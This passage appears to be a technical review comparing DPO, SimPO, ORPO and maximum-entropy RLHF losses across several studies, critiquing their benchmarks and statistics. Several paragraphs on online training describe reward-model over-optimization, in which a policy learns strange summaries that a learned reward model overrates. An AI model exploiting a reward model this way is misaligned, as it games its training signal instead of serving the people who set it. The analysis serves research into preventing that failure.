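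Liu and colleagues also replaced the reference with a stronger model. With Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as the reference, the Mistral model's score rose from 16.25 to 20.25, almost the 20.55 that the reference model gets by itself. The much stronger Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which scores 34.40, gave only 15.37. For Tülu 2, by contrast, the Llama reference raised the best score from 10.46 to 11.17, and the Mistral reference lowered it to 7.85, below the starting model's score. Liu and colleagues suspect that a reference has to resemble the model being trained in order to help.

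With the reference that suited each model, the best $\beta$ was 1. At that value, a pair's weight falls to 0.12 once the policy's log-ratio exceeds the reference's by 2 nats, so training mostly brings the policy's log-ratio up to the reference's and then has little further effect on that pair. A good reference can therefore guide the policy as well as constrain it, but a uniform reference provides no such guidance because it ranks all responses equally.

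### Why $\beta=100$ is hard to take literally

At $\beta=100$, the maximum-entropy optimum makes a response only $e^{0.02}=1.02$ times as probable as one whose reward is lower by 2. A good answer would be barely more likely than a random string, so a model near that optimum would write gibberish. The trained model wrote fluent, if long-winded, English and scored 12.84, so it must have been far from the optimum.

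Liu and colleagues suggest that a large $\beta$ was needed because higher entropy helps prevent degeneration, but the gradient suggests another explanation. The table gives a pair's weight in the bare loss's gradient, $\sigma(-\beta m)$, where $m$ is the winner's log-probability minus the loser's, in nats.

| Winner's lead $m$ | Weight at $\beta=0.01$ | Weight at $\beta=100$ |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
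| −0.05 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.00 |

At $\beta=0.01$, every pair keeps pushing with about half its maximum weight, even when the winner is far ahead. At $\beta=100$, the weight works like a switch. A pair in the wrong order gets full weight, and one in the right order gets none. The loss is then very nearly

$$-\log\sigma(100\,m)\approx 100\,\max(0,-m),$$

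which is a plain ranking loss that is satisfied with a tie. The factor of 100 in front makes little difference to optimizers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient.

On this reading, the large $\beta$ prevents degeneration because each pair stops affecting the update once it is correctly ordered. This would also explain the high ranking accuracy, since misordered pairs supply nearly all of the gradient. No experiment has separated this explanation from the one based on entropy. Training with $\max(0,-m)$ itself could do so, because that loss has no temperature and therefore no entropy interpretation. If the result matched the run at $\beta=100$, entropy would not be needed to explain it.

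### Newer comparisons

Two studies from 2026 compare DPO with SimPO, a reference-free loss, on more recent models. In both, length normalization, the target margin and $\beta$ change along with the reference.

Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026) ran the larger of the two experiments in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*. They trained three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, with five random seeds for each loss, and updated only LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights. Their most useful measure is IFEval, which uses a program to check whether a response follows explicit instructions and needs neither a judge model nor likelihoods.

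| IFEval accuracy (%) | DeepSeek-R1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Ministral-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 63.1 | 59.8 | 70.3 |
| DPO | 65.1 | 60.6 | 71.9 |
| SimPO | 66.5 | 60.9 | 73.9 |
| ORPO | 52.6 | 51.2 | 49.5 |

SimPO scores higher than DPO on all three models, although the gap on Qwen is smaller than the variation between seeds. The paper attributes the average gain of 1.2 points to removing the reference, but the length normalization and the margin could equally be responsible. DPO also ran at its default $\beta$ of 0.1, which Liu and colleagues found too high on each of their three models. ORPO, which also has no reference, did far worse than supervised fine-tuning.

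Adding label smoothing to SimPO raised its average by another 1.1 points, while adding it to DPO lowered DPO's average by 1.0. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane conclude that smoothing bounds the winner's lead, which the reference already does in DPO. But the smoothed version of SimPO used a margin setting of 0.5, while the listed setting for SimPO was 1.0, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of smoothing. DPO's own margin also grew with no sign of a bound in their experiments, as the theory for noiseless labels predicts.

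They then repeated part of the comparison with the usual two stages, supervised fine-tuning on chat data followed by preference training. This time they measured preference accuracy, and they report no results for Qwen. On Ministral, SimPO reached 51.2% and DPO 48.0%. On DeepSeek, the two were nearly equal, with SimPO at 49.2% and DPO at 49.0%. They suggest that the DeepSeek model had little left to learn from UltraFeedback.

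These figures deserve little weight. For its math experiments, the paper defines accuracy as how often the model gives the correct response the higher log-probability. If the same definition applies here, the test measures almost exactly what SimPO trains, whereas DPO is designed to train something else. The scores are all close to 50%, and they are consistent with a test set of 100 pairs, the size the paper gives for its math evaluation. If the test set is that small, SimPO's lead on Ministral is about three pairs. Running five seeds shows how much training varies, but not whether another 100 pairs would give the same order.

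An experiment on math problems is more informative about what the reference does. The researchers trained a model on its own correct and incorrect solutions and replaced DPO's reference with the current policy at regular intervals.

| Reference | Best preference accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fixed starting model | 50% |
| Replaced every 2,000 steps | 68% |
| Replaced every 1,000 steps | 71% |
| Replaced every 500 steps | 71% |
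| Replaced every 200 steps | 73% |
| None (SimPO) | 75% |

Each replacement resets all implicit rewards to zero and all gradient weights to 0.5. If a pair starts at −20 nats and training has brought it to −10, then −10 becomes the new starting point and training again pushes the pair upward from there. This is good evidence that the fixed reference is what keeps DPO from reversing the order of pairs. The test only compares the likelihoods of existing solutions, so it doesn't show that the models with higher accuracy solve more problems.

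In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (June 2026), Sinha, Garg and colleagues compared six training methods on three smaller models, again with LoRA and UltraFeedback. They started from finished chat models. GPT-5.4-mini scored the responses on MT-Bench, a set of conversations in eight categories.

| MT-Bench score | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
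| Starting model | 4.84 | 6.33 | 7.35 |
| DPO | 4.70 | 6.45 | 7.39 |
| SimPO | 4.59 | 6.62 | 7.33 |
| ORPO | 4.70 | 2.12 | 5.41 |

The differences between DPO and SimPO are at most 0.17 and change sign from model to model. With 80 conversation turns per model and no error bars, they aren't evidence that either loss is better. ORPO's collapse on Llama is much too large to be noise. An unsuitable learning rate could have caused it. The missing reference can't be the whole cause, because SimPO also trains without one and got the highest score on the same model.

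Sinha and colleagues mainly studied the models' internal activations. They trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to tell preferred from rejected responses using those activations. The probe worked about as well after SimPO or PPO training as it did on the starting model, but it worked less well on Llama and Qwen after DPO or ORPO training. Only PPO and DPO use a reference, and each pair includes one of them, so using a reference didn't predict how much the internal representation changed.

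The paper's explanation mistakenly groups SimPO with PPO as a method of iterative policy improvement, even though SimPO trains on fixed pairs, as DPO does. Different effective step sizes might explain the pattern, but the study didn't match the methods by how far they moved the weights.

### The maximum-entropy objective online

All the comparisons between DPO and reference-free losses so far use fixed pairs. In theory, the bare loss also has the same ideal optimum as a reinforcement learning objective, reward plus entropy. Çağatan and Akgün maximized that objective directly, using responses that the policy sampled as it trained.

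They used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and had them summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. The training algorithm was RLOO, which samples several responses to a prompt and credits each with its reward minus the average reward of the others. A learned reward model supplied the score $r_\phi$. The two objectives gave each response a total reward of

$$r_\phi(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad r_\phi(x,y)-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi(y\mid x).$$

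The first is ordinary KL-regularized RLHF. The second rewards entropy divided by length, because a model could otherwise increase the bonus just by writing more. GPT-4o-mini then compared the summaries with human-written ones. Over-optimization here means that the policy exploits the reward model and the summaries get worse.

| Model | Learning rate | KL-regularized | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
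| 1B | $10^{-6}$ | stable | over-optimizes |
| 1B | $10^{-7}$ | – | stable, beats the starting model |
| 2.8B | $10^{-6}$ | stable | ruled out after rapid over-optimization at higher rates |
| 2.8B | $10^{-7}$ and $5\times10^{-8}$ | – | over-optimizes |
| 6.9B | $10^{-6}$ | stable | over-optimizes |
| 6.9B | $10^{-7}$ | – | stable |

Çağatan and Akgün tried six entropy coefficients from 0.01 to 0.5 at 2.8 billion parameters, and no maximum-entropy variant beat the starting model. KL-regularized training remained stable at a learning rate ten to twenty times as high.

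Even when maximum-entropy training worked, the entropy bonus was not the reason. The 1B model did about equally well at $10^{-7}$ with the entropy coefficient set to zero, which leaves no regularizer. The entropy bonus shrank over time in the stable runs and grew in the failed ones.

The two penalties have very different effects on text that exploits the reward model. Suppose the policy has learned to produce a strange 50-token summary that the reward model overrates. Its log-likelihood is −40 under the policy and −200 under the starting model. With their KL coefficient of 0.05, the penalty is $0.05\times160=8$, which is very large for rewards normalized to a spread of about 1. With an entropy coefficient of 0.1, the summary gets a bonus of $0.1\times40/50=0.08$. Only the starting model's likelihood shows that the summary is strange, and the entropy term doesn't use it.

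The example also shows that the entropy term in the test was weaker than the KL term. For a 50-token summary, even the largest entropy coefficient, 0.5, amounts to only 0.01 per nat of log-likelihood, a fifth of the KL coefficient, so it is unsurprising that setting the entropy coefficient to zero changed little. A stronger entropy term would probably not have fixed the runs, though, because it would also increase the implied bonus for responses the starting model rarely gives.

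Çağatan and Akgün also narrowed the range within which the algorithm may change the policy at each update, from 0.2 to as little as $10^{-4}$. The 2.8B model still drifted faster and faster and eventually over-optimized, so large individual updates weren't the cause. They then reversed the sign of the entropy term so that it penalized entropy. On the 1B model, this gave stable training at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, where every maximum-entropy run had failed, and with a coefficient of 0.05 it was competitive with KL regularization. On the 2.8B model, no coefficient gave a stable improvement.

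Each setting had a single random seed. The contrast with KL regularization appears at all three sizes and across many settings, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Oddly, the middle-sized model fails while the smaller and larger ones succeed, but Çağatan and Akgün say they can't separate this pattern from variation between runs. The study also covers only one task and one old family of models.

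### Why fixed pairs and fresh samples may differ

Unlike online training, offline training has no reward model to exploit. The bare loss and SimPO use only recorded responses, so if strange text becomes more likely as a side effect, the loss neither discourages nor rewards it. In online training, the policy samples the strange text, the reward model may overrate it, and the next update then makes it more common. A KL penalty interrupts this loop, but an entropy bonus does not.

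Çağatan and Akgün present their account of the difference as a hypothesis. It has several parts, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Limited movement is the explanation with the most support. With a lower learning rate, SimPO no longer failed offline on the 1B model or online on the 1B and 6.9B models. Small steps and short training can therefore partly replace the reference in both settings, but they weren't enough for the 2.8B model online, even at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-8}$.

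The target margin is a weaker candidate, since larger margins only made the failed offline runs worse. A moderate margin helped at the lower learning rate. These results suggest that the margin sharpens learning when something else already limits movement, but doesn't provide that limit itself.

Training on fixed pairs doesn't necessarily keep the policy close to its starting point either. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane tracked divergence from the starting model during offline training on math problems. It grew 214-fold under SimPO and 2.6-fold under DPO with data from 500 problems, and 418-fold and 2.3-fold with the full dataset. Yet after training on UltraFeedback, SimPO scored at least as well as DPO on IFEval. These results come from different training data, so they aren't conclusive, but they suggest that a policy can move far from its starting point offline without getting worse. It may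 matter more whether something steers the policy toward a reward model's mistakes.

None of these studies tested that last point directly, because the online runs differ from the offline ones in the loss, the source of the responses and the use of a reward model. A cleaner experiment would train two models with the SimPO loss, one on a fixed set of pairs and the other on responses sampled during training, with the same reward model labeling both. If only the second model over-optimized, the cause would be the fresh samples and the reward model errors they expose. Repeating the online run with a more accurate reward model would show how much of the failure comes from those errors.
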